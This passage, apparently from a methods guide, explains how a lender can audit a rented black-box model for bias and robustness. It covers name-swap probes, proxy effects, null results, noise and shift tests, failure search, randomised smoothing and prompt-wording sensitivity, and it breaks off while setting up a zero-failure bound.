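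A tester who sees only decisions will also miss any effect on applicants far from the cut-off. A name might lower every applicant's score slightly but change the decision only in borderline cases, so the gap in decisions would change if the lender received more borderline applications. If the model returns its scores, the tester can measure the effect on every applicant.

Finally, the calculation treats the pairs as independent. Ten files sent with 100 pairs of names each would also make 1,000 pairs, but one odd file could produce most of the flips. Gao, Jiang and Yan dealt with this problem in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 language models. They sent each model 24,024 pairs of invented candidates, four pairs for each of 6,006 real job postings, and asked whether to call the candidate. To calculate confidence intervals, they repeatedly drew random samples of whole postings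 instead of single pairs.

The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, approved only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.1 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Two of those nine results are no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models after the initial training on text. But one model from 2023 is weak evidence for how that whole generation behaved.

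### Flips that have nothing to do with the attribute

A language model may change its decision even when the input stays the same. These random flips should go both ways about equally, so they don't bias the net gap, but they can make the total number of flips very misleading.

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni et al., 2026) measured this variation with a null counterfactual, scoring 572 unaltered CVs seven times each. For each job, the researchers compared the five best candidates in each run with a shortlist of the five best by average score. A typical run left out about 30% of the shortlisted candidates with GPT-6 Luna and 18% with GPT-6.1 Sol. When the researchers added a name or a demographic detail to a shortlisted CV, GPT-6 Luna dropped the candidate 25–50% of the time, which a tester without the reruns could easily have attributed to the added information.

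The same audit covered JEV, a model that returns probabilities instead of text and gives almost the same result every time, so even very small effects were detectable. On a 100-point scale, Black names scored 0.24 points higher than white names, and Asian names scored 0.11 points lower. The two GPT-6 models showed no significant effects, but this doesn't show that they are fairer than JEV. Some of GPT-6 Luna's estimated effects were as large as JEV's, and random variation could have prevented them from being detected.

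### Attributes that act through other inputs

A model that never receives an applicant's race can still treat racial groups differently. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk et al., 2016) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders left race out of their decisions but used postcodes. In a segregated city, postcode is a proxy for race because it reveals much of the same information. A probe that changes only race would miss this difference in treatment.

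Adler and colleagues measure indirect influence by altering the other inputs until they no longer reveal the attribute. Suppose the median income is 30,000 in one group and 40,000 in the other. The tester moves both medians to 35,000, does the same at every other percentile, and repeats the process for each of the other inputs. The tester then sends the altered records to the model and compares its accuracy with the original:

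indirect influence = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the altered data

The method needs no access to the model's internals, but the lender would have to know which group each past borrower belongs to, and many lenders don't record this. The method also alters one input at a time, so a combination of inputs might still reveal the group. Accuracy is an awkward measure of influence because removing an unjustified penalty against a group can make the model more accurate, and the influence then comes out negative. The lender could avoid that problem by comparing the scores before and after the alteration instead.

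Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a simpler method that needs two queries per decision. The tester lists the protected attributes and their known proxies, sets them all to the values of an advantaged group, and resubmits the application. The lender could replace every postcode with one from a prosperous district and see which refusals turn into approvals. On census data, reviewers who checked the 5% of decisions with the strongest signs of harm found 55% of the people whom the proxies had harmed. Barach defines harm by the same resetting of inputs, which makes this result less impressive. The method also misses any proxy that the tester fails to list. Even after Barach corrected the flagged decisions, the gap between groups remained too large to pass the usual American legal test, because features treated as merit also carried information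 about the group. The lender would probably have the same problem with income.

A more ambitious approach changes everything that the attribute has caused. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction *Ŷ* counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. For a person with protected attribute *A* = *a* and other characteristics *X* = *x*, this means that

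P(*Ŷ*(*A* ← *a*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*A* ← *a*′) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every prediction *y* and every other possible value *a*′. The arrow means that the attribute is set to that value and that everything it causes changes too. The calculation has three steps. It first infers the person's unobserved background from what is known, then changes the attribute, and finally recalculates whatever depends on it, including the prediction.

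In Kusner and colleagues' car insurance example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. With invented numbers, let a person's taste for red cars be *X* = 2*A* + *U*, where *A* is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and *U* is aggressiveness. An insurer that sets prices by *X* overcharges the group and violates counterfactual fairness, but changing *A* alone doesn't affect its prices, because race isn't an input. An insurer that uses *X* − 2*A* recovers *U* exactly, so it prices everyone by their driving and satisfies counterfactual fairness. Yet changing *A* while holding *X* fixed moves this insurer's price by 2, which looks like serious discrimination.

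A tester can't establish counterfactual fairness with queries alone, because they must also know which other inputs to change and by how much. That requires a causal model of society that includes, for example, how a person's race affects their income, job and address. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. A later defence of the idea, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), accepts that counterfactual fairness "inherits all the demands" of an account of causality. The simple probe tests something narrower but doesn't need a causal model.

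### Objections to changing one attribute

Critics of name-based probes point out that a name signals social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether employers were reacting to class, using birth records that gave the share of mothers with a high-school education for each first name. If they were, names associated with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks. The correlation between mothers' education and callbacks was negative but not statistically significant in each of the four groups (white women, Black women, white men and Black men). The test is weak because each group had at most nine names, but it does not support the class explanation.

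More recent evidence indicates that a model can associate a surname with high social status without favouring applicants who have it. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight language models on surnames from Chile, where some are strongly associated with the elite. The models first had to guess people's schools and universities from their surnames, and seven gave elite surnames a significantly higher probability of high status than common ones, by as much as 62 percentage points. But when the models scored otherwise identical applicants, elite surnames made almost no difference to five models' scores, and the results for the other three were too imprecise to rule out a small effect.

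Neither result rules out class as an explanation for a gap that a tester finds in another model. This may not matter much to the lender, which would object to a name affecting a loan whether the name signaled race or class. But it should report the gap as an effect of the names it used, and it should use several names per group. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, callback rates for Black women ranged from 2.2% for Aisha to 9.6% for Ebony, while Emily got 7.9%. Much of this variation was probably due to chance, but an experiment with only Emily and Ebony would have found a gap in favor of the Black applicant, the opposite of the overall result.

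Age raises a different difficulty because other details in the file depend on it. Suppose a loan file gives a birth year of 1990, a degree in 2012 and a first job in 2013. If the tester changes only the birth year, to 1960, the applicant now graduated at 52, and the model may react to the unusual career instead of the age. If the tester also moves the degree to 1982, the applicant needs another 30 years of work history, which a lender could legitimately take into account. The tester can remove the dates that reveal the conflict, or change the age by only a few years, although the effect may then be too small to detect. The tester can also run both versions, with and without the longer history, and report the results separately.

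Some lawyers and philosophers reject the idea that an attribute can be isolated, at least when the attribute is race. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that measuring the effect of race requires changing a person's race and leaving everything else the same. This would be possible if race were a physical trait like freckles, but if race is a product of social history, it also affects what the rest of a résumé means. Because of school segregation, for instance, an employer may read the same high-school diploma differently for a Black and a white applicant, so two résumés with identical words don't describe identical candidates. Kohler-Hausmann still values experiments with matched résumés as evidence of discrimination, but argues that they persuade people because most of us already believe that candidates with those credentials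 deserve equal treatment, not because they isolate the effect of race.

The law often frames the question in the way that Kohler-Hausmann rejects. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who says the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and all else had been equal. The post calls this a conceptual error. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) also challenge the common defence that the experiment changes only the race that the decision-maker perceives.

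A tester can accept most of this argument and still use the probe. The two files are identical except for the few words the tester changed, so if the output differs, the name changed it, whether the model reacts to the name itself or reads the diploma differently because of it. That finding doesn't depend on any theory of race. The objection does apply if the tester calls the difference discrimination, because that takes a moral or legal argument about how the lender should treat such applicants. A difference of zero also doesn't show that the model is fair.

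### Why audits disagree

Many researchers have probed language models with names, and their results conflict. Of the eight earlier audits listed in *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), two found that models favoured women and minorities, four found the opposite, and two found both. One of those last two audits found that models preferred women when choosing among candidates but suggested lower salaries for them. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports mixed evidence from India too. One study found that models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often, while another, which swapped names in interview transcripts, detected no significant effect.

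Lukk suspected that the form of the question was responsible and tested this on 14 models with 600 invented appeals for financial help. The models scored Black claimants 0.09 points higher than white ones when rating one appeal at a time from 1 to 5. When they ranked several appeals side by side, Black claimants ranked no higher or lower than white ones, and Asian claimants ranked 0.067 positions lower.

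The models also divided $10,000 among several claimants. When the appeals differed only in names that suggested different races, nearly every model split the money equally. Lukk then disguised the test by giving each claimant a different story, with each story assigned equally often to every group. The average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. Some of that increase may be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, and random variation alone makes such an average positive. All of these effects were small compared with those of the stories. Claimants whose troubles had an outside cause received $469 more than those who had caused their own.

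In their literature review *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) cite their own earlier audit of emergency triage, in which changing the patient's gender changed 10–44% of decisions, depending on the model. They also cite a study that repeated identical prompts to clinical agents based on six models and found that 2.5–24% of the actions changed. The tasks were different, but the overlap between the two ranges suggests that some of the triage changes were random.

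### Vohra and Ravikiran's audit

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026), Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. For each field, they paired each of 12 invented profiles with 40 names, five for each sex in each of four racial groups. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, accepted or refused them, and ranked applications in groups of four.

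The main analysis compared four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants) with white or male ones in three fields and three formats, making 36 comparisons. At the usual 5% level, nearly two of them would look significant by chance, so Vohra and Ravikiran corrected for the number of tests. None of the 36 was significant after the correction. They had chosen in advance, as their most important test, whether the result for Black job applicants reverses between rating and ranking. There was no significant difference there either, with an estimate of 0.01 standard deviations and an interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

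These results don't rule out an effect of names, and a small advantage for Black applicants in hiring ratings is quite plausible. Their ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants', about half of Lukk's figure, and four of the five models rated them higher. The uncorrected interval, 0.002 to 0.092, just excludes zero. When the researchers turned on step-by-step reasoning for two of the models, the advantage in those models fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points.

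The order in which applicants were listed affected their ranking about as much as any demographic attribute did. The applicant listed first ranked 0.11 positions higher on average, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations, but the data can't establish which effect is larger. A tester who always listed one group first could mistake the effect of position for a preference for that group, so the order needs to be balanced across groups.

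The models usually recognised the obvious tests. When the four applications differed only in the name, the models gave all four the same rank every time. In a separate session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its request and asked what the request was for. The models described 89% of these requests as tests of fairness or bias, but they said the same of 89% of requests in which the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. They tied those applications every time as well. The ties therefore don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference. Otherwise identical applications deserve equal ranks, and testing with them doesn't show how a model ranks people who differ in more than one such detail.

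For this reason, the ranking results come from disguised tests, which mixed stronger and weaker profiles and balanced the names across them. The models' free-text answers identified only 2% of these as fairness tests. When the researchers provided a list of possible purposes, the figure was 70%. It was 74% for similar requests with no demographic contrast, so the list itself seems to have prompted the answer.

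Vohra and Ravikiran also made a mistake that other testers could easily repeat. In an extra experiment with reworded instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than white ones under one wording. This happened because the schedule for assigning names had given Black names to weaker applications. Those applications had averaged 2.96 points under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to −0.01. A tester who sends only some of the possible pairs should check that each group received equally good applications.

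### What makes a null result informative

An audit can find no difference because none exists or because it was too small to detect one. To distinguish these cases, the tester can calculate a detection floor, the smallest effect that the audit would probably have found. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success, it is

detection floor ≈ 2.8 × standard error

In Vohra and Ravikiran's first set of hiring rankings, the standard error was 0.090 positions, so the smallest effect the audit could reliably detect was 0.25 positions. It would probably have missed an effect the size of Lukk's ranking penalty, which was 0.067 positions. The researchers therefore added 3,000 rankings. With these and a different statistical model, the standard error fell to 0.027 positions.

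The researchers then ran an equivalence test, which presumes an effect exists until the data rule it out. The tester chooses a margin in advance and concludes that the effect is smaller only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within it. Their margin was 0.067 positions, and the data limited any effect on Black job applicants to 0.052. This is evidence against a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's in hiring, although the researchers decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first result. In lending and triage, the data could rule out only effects larger than 0.13 and 0.23 positions, so a penalty as large as Lukk's could still exist there.

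Allowing the models to give tied ranks may also explain part of the difference from Lukk's result. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's original appeals on their own five models, both effects had the same direction as before, but the intervals included zero.

A floor calculated from a formula depends on the statistics being right, and planting disparities is a direct way to check them. Vohra and Ravikiran added known differences to the triage rankings and reran their analysis. It recovered a planted difference of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated differences of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but the intervals included zero, so the analysis couldn't reliably detect effects that small.

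Recovering differences planted in the results shows only that the analysis works. If the models had failed to associate the names with any racial group, the analysis would still have recovered every planted difference, and the audit would have found nothing. Vohra and Ravikiran didn't measure how well the models recognised the names. A tester can check this by asking the model, in a separate session, what each name suggests. The tester can also include a change that should matter, such as a missed payment, and confirm that it affects the decisions.

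For the lender's 1,000 pairs, 42 of which flipped, the same reasoning gives a standard error of about 0.65 points and a floor of about 1.8 points. The test had about an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.8 points, but it would probably have missed a gap of 1 point. To lower the floor to 0.5 points at the same rate of flips, the lender would need about 13,000 pairs, or 26,000 queries.

One audit can produce both informative and uninformative null results. Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models on descriptions of patients in pain that differed only in the patient's race and sex, which were sometimes stated and sometimes suggested by a name. None of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. The data ruled out differences of more than one point on a ten-point scale in pain ratings. But their first study, of four models, couldn't rule out differences of about 20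 percentage points in opioid decisions, which would matter a great deal to patients. The choice of model and settings made a much larger difference. The same white male reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and settings.

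## Robustness tests

Counterfactual probes change inputs that shouldn't affect the decision, while robustness tests also deal with inputs that should, such as income and debt. The lender needs to know how far the score moves when those figures are slightly wrong, when next year's applicants differ from last year's, or when an applicant chooses what figures to report in order to get a loan. Each of these questions needs its own test, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

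### Ordinary noise

Real inputs contain errors. An applicant who earns 41,200 writes 41,000, or a credit bureau misses a recent application. Let *D*(*x*) be the decision on application *x*, and let δ be a random error of realistic size. The flip rate is the probability that the error changes the decision:

flip rate = P(*D*(*x* + δ) ≠ *D*(*x*))

The test applications come from the operating distribution. The flip rate helps the lender decide which applications it can settle from the score alone and which need supporting documents. *Testing Framework for Black-box AI Models* (Aggarwal, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021) describes AITEST, an IBM tool that measures the flip rate for typing errors in text and for changes in tabular data.

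The flip rate means little unless δ resembles the errors that occur in practice. To estimate these errors, the lender could compare declared income with payslips for a few hundred past applications. The average difference shows whether applicants tend to overstate their income, and the spread around it gives the size of the noise. If the lender has only two equally unreliable figures for each person, and their errors are independent, the spread of the difference between them is √2 times the spread of the error in either one.

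Suppose the comparison gives a typical error of 2%, and the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10%. The tester changes each income by 2% and recalculates the debt ratio to match. If this moves the log-odds by 0.02, the lender's decision can change only for applicants with scores between about 9.8% and 10.2%. Suppose 24 of 3,000 applicants are in that band. If errors are equally likely to go up or down, about 12 of their decisions change, so the flip rate is 0.4% across all applicants and 50% within the band.

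For small errors and a smooth model, the same result follows from a simple approximation:

flip rate ≈ *g* × *b* × *e* = 0.2 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.4%

Here *g* is the share of applicants per unit of log-odds at the cut-off, *b* is the change in log-odds per unit of relative change in income, and *e* is the average size of the error. The lender could halve the flip rate without changing the model by moving its cut-off to a score that half as many applicants have. A low flip rate may therefore reflect the position of the cut-off more than the quality of the model.

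Decisions can also flip far from the cut-off if the model's output jumps. In the earlier example, the vendor's model doubles the odds of default above a debt ratio of 0.45. A 2% fall in income that pushes the ratio from 0.445 to 0.454 could then raise an applicant's risk from 5.5% to more than 10%. The tester should therefore resend a random sample of all applications, as well as the borderline ones.

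### A changed population

A noise test keeps the same applicants and disturbs their data. A shift test asks how the model would perform on different applicants, or on similar ones in different conditions. If *L*(*x*) measures the model's error on case *x*, the quantity of interest is

change in performance = E_new[*L*(*x*)] − E_old[*L*(*x*)]

where each E is an average over one population. The lender needs this before it opens a branch in a new region or starts lending to a new kind of customer.

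Reweighting estimates the new average from old cases. Suppose the *N* cases come from distribution *q*, and the lender wants the average for distribution *p*:

E_p[*L*] ≈ (1/*N*) Σ [*p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)] *L*(*xᵢ*)

Past cases get more weight if their type will become more common. For example, suppose 1,600 of the lender's 2,000 past borrowers were salaried and 400 were self-employed. The model predicted that 4% of the salaried borrowers would default, and 4% did. It predicted 6% for the self-employed, but 9% defaulted. Overall, it underestimated the default rate by 0.6 percentage points. If 40% of next year's borrowers will be self-employed, each self-employed borrower's loan gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each salaried borrower's loan gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The expected underestimate doubles to 1.2 percentage points.

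Unequal weights make the data less informative. The effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², falls from 2,000 to 1,600 in this example. If the self-employed made up 80% of next year's borrowers, it would fall to about 615. Reweighting cannot account for people missing from the old data, such as applicants the lender has always refused. It also assumes that borrowers with the same inputs will default as often as before.

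Slicing, which reports the results for each subgroup separately, lets the lender work out the effect of any future mix of subgroups, but each slice contains fewer cases. With 36 defaults among 400 self-employed borrowers, the standard error of their default rate is 1.4 points, so the 3-point gap is only about twice that. A tester who examines 20 slices should expect about one gap that large by chance.

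Stress scenarios test the model under changed conditions. For example, the lender's records may show that in the last downturn incomes fell by 4%, debt ratios rose by 0.03 and applicants made one more credit application each. Since these changes happened together, the tester makes them all at once to current applications and scores the applications again. The result shows how many people the lender would refuse in a similar downturn. It doesn't show whether the predicted risks would be right, because people with the same income and debt may default more often in a downturn. To check that, the lender would need to back-test the model on loans made shortly before the last downturn.

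In AITEST's version of this what-if test, the user specifies a new distribution and the tool generates artificial cases to match it. In Aggarwal and colleagues' trials, results on these cases differed from those on ordinary test data by 15% to 194%, depending on the property tested. The tool generates the cases from the model's training data, so a buyer would have to use its own records instead.

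### Searching for the worst input

The worst-case question concerns the most damaging input in a set *B*(*x*) of inputs close to *x*:

worst-case change = max |*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)| over all *x*′ in *B*(*x*)

Much of the research on this question involves images, where *B*(*x*) contains changes too small for people to notice. According to *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), the accuracy of modern classifiers often falls to nearly 0% under the worst such change. For the lender, *B*(*x*) should contain the changes an applicant could make without being caught, such as overstating income by 5% or delaying another credit application. The test results help the lender decide which inputs to verify.

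Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe how engineers search for failures in systems such as cars and aircraft using only simulated inputs and outputs. They distinguish three tasks. If *F* is the set of inputs that cause a failure and *p* is the operating distribution, the tasks are:

- falsification: find any *x* in *F*
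- most-likely failure analysis: find the *x* in *F* with the highest *p*(*x*)
- failure probability estimation: calculate P(*x* in *F*) when *x* comes from *p*

Falsification needs a precise definition of failure and a margin that measures how close each input comes to it. For aircraft, a failure might be coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of another aircraft at the same time. For the lender's rule that more debt never lowers the predicted risk, the margin is the predicted risk with more debt minus the predicted risk with less, and a negative margin is a failure. An evolutionary search starts with random applications, keeps those with the lowest margins, combines and alters them, and repeats the process. Simulated annealing, another common method, sometimes accepts an application with a higher margin so that it doesn't get stuck.

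The first failure the search finds may be too strange to matter, such as an applicant with a week-old credit file and a debt ratio of 0.9. Corso and colleagues describe an objective function for finding the most likely failure. The function changes once the search reaches *F*, and the search then lowers its value by finding more probable failures. The tester needs an estimate of *p*, which the lender could make from its past applications.

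### Estimating how often a model fails

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to sample from the operating distribution and count failures, but this takes many samples when failures are rare. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that estimating a probability of about 10⁻ʳ to within 10% takes 10ʳ⁺² samples. The lender's 10,000 queries would be enough for a failure rate of 1%, but a rate of 0.1% would take 100,000.

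Importance sampling reduces the cost by sampling more often where failures are likely, then correcting for it with the same weights as before:

P̂ = (1/*N*) Σ [*p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)] × 1{*xᵢ* in *F*}

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and *q* is now a distribution that the tester chooses. Suppose the tester suspects that the model fails on applicants with new credit files and many recent applications, who make up 1% of all applicants. The tester draws half of 1,000 queries from this group and finds 50 failures there and none elsewhere. Each failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.1%, with a standard error of about 0.014 percentage points. Plain sampling would need about 53,000 queries to reach the same standard error.

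*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that if *q* neglects a group of failures, the estimate can be far too low and still look precise. For example, suppose a model has one input, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and fails above 4 or below −3. A tester who knows only about the failures above 4 draws samples centred on 4. The estimate settles near 0.003%, but the true probability is about 0.14%, some 44 times as high. A sample would fall below −3 only about once in 800 billion queries, so the tester would see no sign of the error in the results.

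Corso and colleagues mention combining the estimate with one from plain sampling as one safeguard. A tester can also choose *q* with a surrogate model, as in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026). *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) describes a surrogate-based search that performs all three of the survey's tasks at once. But a surrogate that doesn't reproduce a fault could direct the samples away from it.

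Language models have no obvious distribution of inputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) creates one by using a small language model's internal representation of tokens to turn random numbers into 40-token prompts. The paper then estimates how often these prompts produce answers of at least 20,000 tokens, which are expensive for whoever pays for the output. The method starts with up to 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 with the longest answers and changes them slightly to get 900 more whose answers are at least as long. It repeats this until enough answers reach 20,000 tokens. If it keeps the top 10% twice and 30% of the last set reaches the target, the estimated probability of such an answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%.

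The estimate was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 after 1,900 queries and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 after 3,700, both with high reasoning settings. In four comparisons on open models, the average estimates agreed with those from plain sampling. But replacing the small model that produces the prompts changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nvidia model, the probability was 55% with one set of prompts and 0.9% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against treating these figures as real-world failure rates. The figures are suitable for comparing models on the same prompts.

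### Why a failed search is weak evidence

If the tester runs 3,000 queries searching for violations of the debt rule and finds none, the model may never break the rule, or the search may have tried the wrong inputs. A guided search relies on a score that falls as it approaches a violation. If the model breaks the rule only for one postcode, or the vendor returns only "approve" or "decline", the results for neighbouring inputs don't show that a violation is near.

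Corso and colleagues write that confidence in a system grows with further sampling if no failures appear. How much it grows depends on how the tester chose the samples. The standard bounds on a failure rate after zero failures assume independent draws from the operating distribution. A guided search does not meet this assumption because it chooses each input based on earlier results.

A model that withstands one set of attacks may still fail against stronger ones. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports that stronger attacks later broke many of the defences proposed to protect image classifiers from small malicious changes to their inputs. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that robustness against a fixed set of attacks was up to 30 points higher than the accuracy its method could guarantee. Some of that gap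 arises because the guarantee is conservative and the two figures are counted differently, but some may arise because the fixed set left out stronger attacks.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification, or searching for a failure, tends to converge on a single failure and leave the others unexplored. A vendor that fixes only the reported failure may leave most of the problem in place.

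### Randomised smoothing

One method gives a real guarantee against the worst nearby input, and it needs only queries. Randomised smoothing sends many noisy copies of an input to a classifier *f* and takes a majority vote. Salman and colleagues write the result as a new classifier *g*:

*g*(*x*) = the class *c* with the highest P(*f*(*x* + δ) = *c*), where δ ~ N(0, σ²*I*)

The noise δ is normally distributed, with standard deviation σ in every input. If the winning class has probability *p*_A and the runner-up *p*_B, the vote can't change for any input within a distance

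*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to the matching point on the standard normal curve. The formula works because two nearby inputs have largely overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so their votes can't differ much. With only two classes, it simplifies to *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A).

For example, the lender could add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the logarithm of an applicant's income, which is about 5% of income, and keep the other inputs fixed. If the model approves 950 of 1,000 noisy copies, the lender can be 99% confident that *p*_A is at least 0.93. Then *R* is 0.05 × 1.48 = 0.074, and the vote would still be "approve" if the applicant's income were up to 7% lower.

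This guarantee applies to the vote, not to *f*, the model the lender bought. Suppose a fault makes *f* reject everyone with an income between 40,000 and 40,100. For an applicant who earns 40,050, only about 2% of the noisy copies fall in that range, so the vote is "approve" by a wide margin, but *f* still rejects the application. Salman and colleagues say their method makes the new classifier robust, "not the old pretrained classifier". *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) lists this as a key limitation of its own version.

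To benefit from the guarantee, the lender would have to use the vote for every real decision, and each vote would take many queries. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report that a tight guarantee usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 queries per input. Their method is faster, but it uses the model's internal workings, which a buyer can't see.

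*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) presents a method that needs only query access and uses fewer queries, but gives a weaker guarantee. In one image test, it used 51 queries per image instead of 2,000 and certified 56% of images instead of 70%. The guarantee limits how often the method approves a prediction that a small change has flipped. In this test, the limit was 5% of inputs on average. These errors could all fall on one kind of input, such as one group of a lender's applicants.

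Smoothing also works poorly on models that weren't trained on noisy data, because their answers vary too much. Salman and colleagues dealt with this by cleaning up each noisy image before sending it to the classifier. On a standard set of photographs, the share of images with a correct and guaranteed answer at a radius of 0.5 rose from 4% to 31%. A classifier trained on noisy images reached 52%. They also used the method on commercial image services, including Google's and Microsoft Azure's, using only queries.

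### Rewording and typing errors

For a language model, the usual robustness test changes the wording of a prompt but keeps its meaning. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made such changes to six sets of multiple-choice questions. For each kind of change, they recorded the drop in accuracy under the worst variant. The average drops, in percentage points, included:

| Model | Typos, spacing and similar | Padding with symbols or blank lines | Added context | Paraphrase |
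|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A single change altered the ranking of the four models in 63% of cases, so a buyer who compares vendors on clean text could pick the wrong one for messy text. However, the worst of several variants always scores lower than the typical one, and the researchers ran each test only once, so the drops include some random variation. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably hurt its results, and newer models have since replaced all four.

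In other experiments, strong models were much steadier. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that on 1,037 questions from law school admission tests, GPT-5 scored 98.6–98.8% and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.8–98.0% across three prompt styles. That experiment changed the instructions but not the questions, while Romanou and colleagues made a wider range of changes to the prompts, including typing errors. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) compared answers to four equivalent prompts about medical images. In its more complex setting, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost perfectly consistent across prompts, but several weaker open models often changed their answers.

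Some reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that rigid answer matching often marked correct answers as wrong because the model had phrased them differently from the expected answer.

Wording seems to matter more when a task has no single right answer. In *AlienBench* (2026), models described an imaginary creature from another planet, and other models judged how far it departed from familiar life. Across six wordings of the request, GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.1 to 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.8 to 6.6. Each average covers only ten answers, so chance may explain part of the range. By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 prompts and found no reliable change in four models' choices about what to protect first,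 though it cautions that other rewordings might have had an effect.

Ratings are also sensitive to how the prompt is written. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) asked Gemma3 27b, a mid-sized open model, to grade 2,780 research articles. The correlation between its grades and an expert's ranged from 0.18 to 0.28 across equivalent wordings of the prompt. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that models' ratings of text depended on the rating scale, and that adding explicit criteria didn't make them more stable. The lender therefore can't assume that a model would put loan files in the same order on a scale from 1 to 5 as on a scale from 1 to 10.

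Repeating a prompt doesn't show whether a model's answer depends on the prompt's wording. In an experiment on choosing genes for further study, *When Stability Fails* (2026) found that two similar prompts could produce different answers even when each prompt produced nearly the same answer every time.

The lender writes its own instructions to the model, so it can keep the wording fixed. It has less control over the loan files, which contain other people's typing errors and odd formatting. The tester should therefore measure the flip rate by adding errors to the files at the rate they occur in practice, and separately try a few equivalent wordings of the instructions. If the results depend on the wording, the lender can average over several wordings, which the study of research articles found to be a good strategy for every model it tested. This takes one query per wording, and the lender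 then has to validate the average, because the model's errors measured under a single wording no longer describe the system the lender uses.

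## What a finite number of queries can prove

Suppose the lender's rented language model summarises 3,000 loan files, and a reviewer checks every summary against its file and finds that none leaves out a missed payment. This result can support an upper limit on how often the model makes that error, but only if the tester chose the files in the right way. It can't prove that the model never makes the error, because the next file could produce the first failure.

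### The zero-failure bound

Let *p* be the failure rate, the share of files in the operating distribution on which the model fails. If the tester draws *n* files independently from that distribution, all *n* summaries pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

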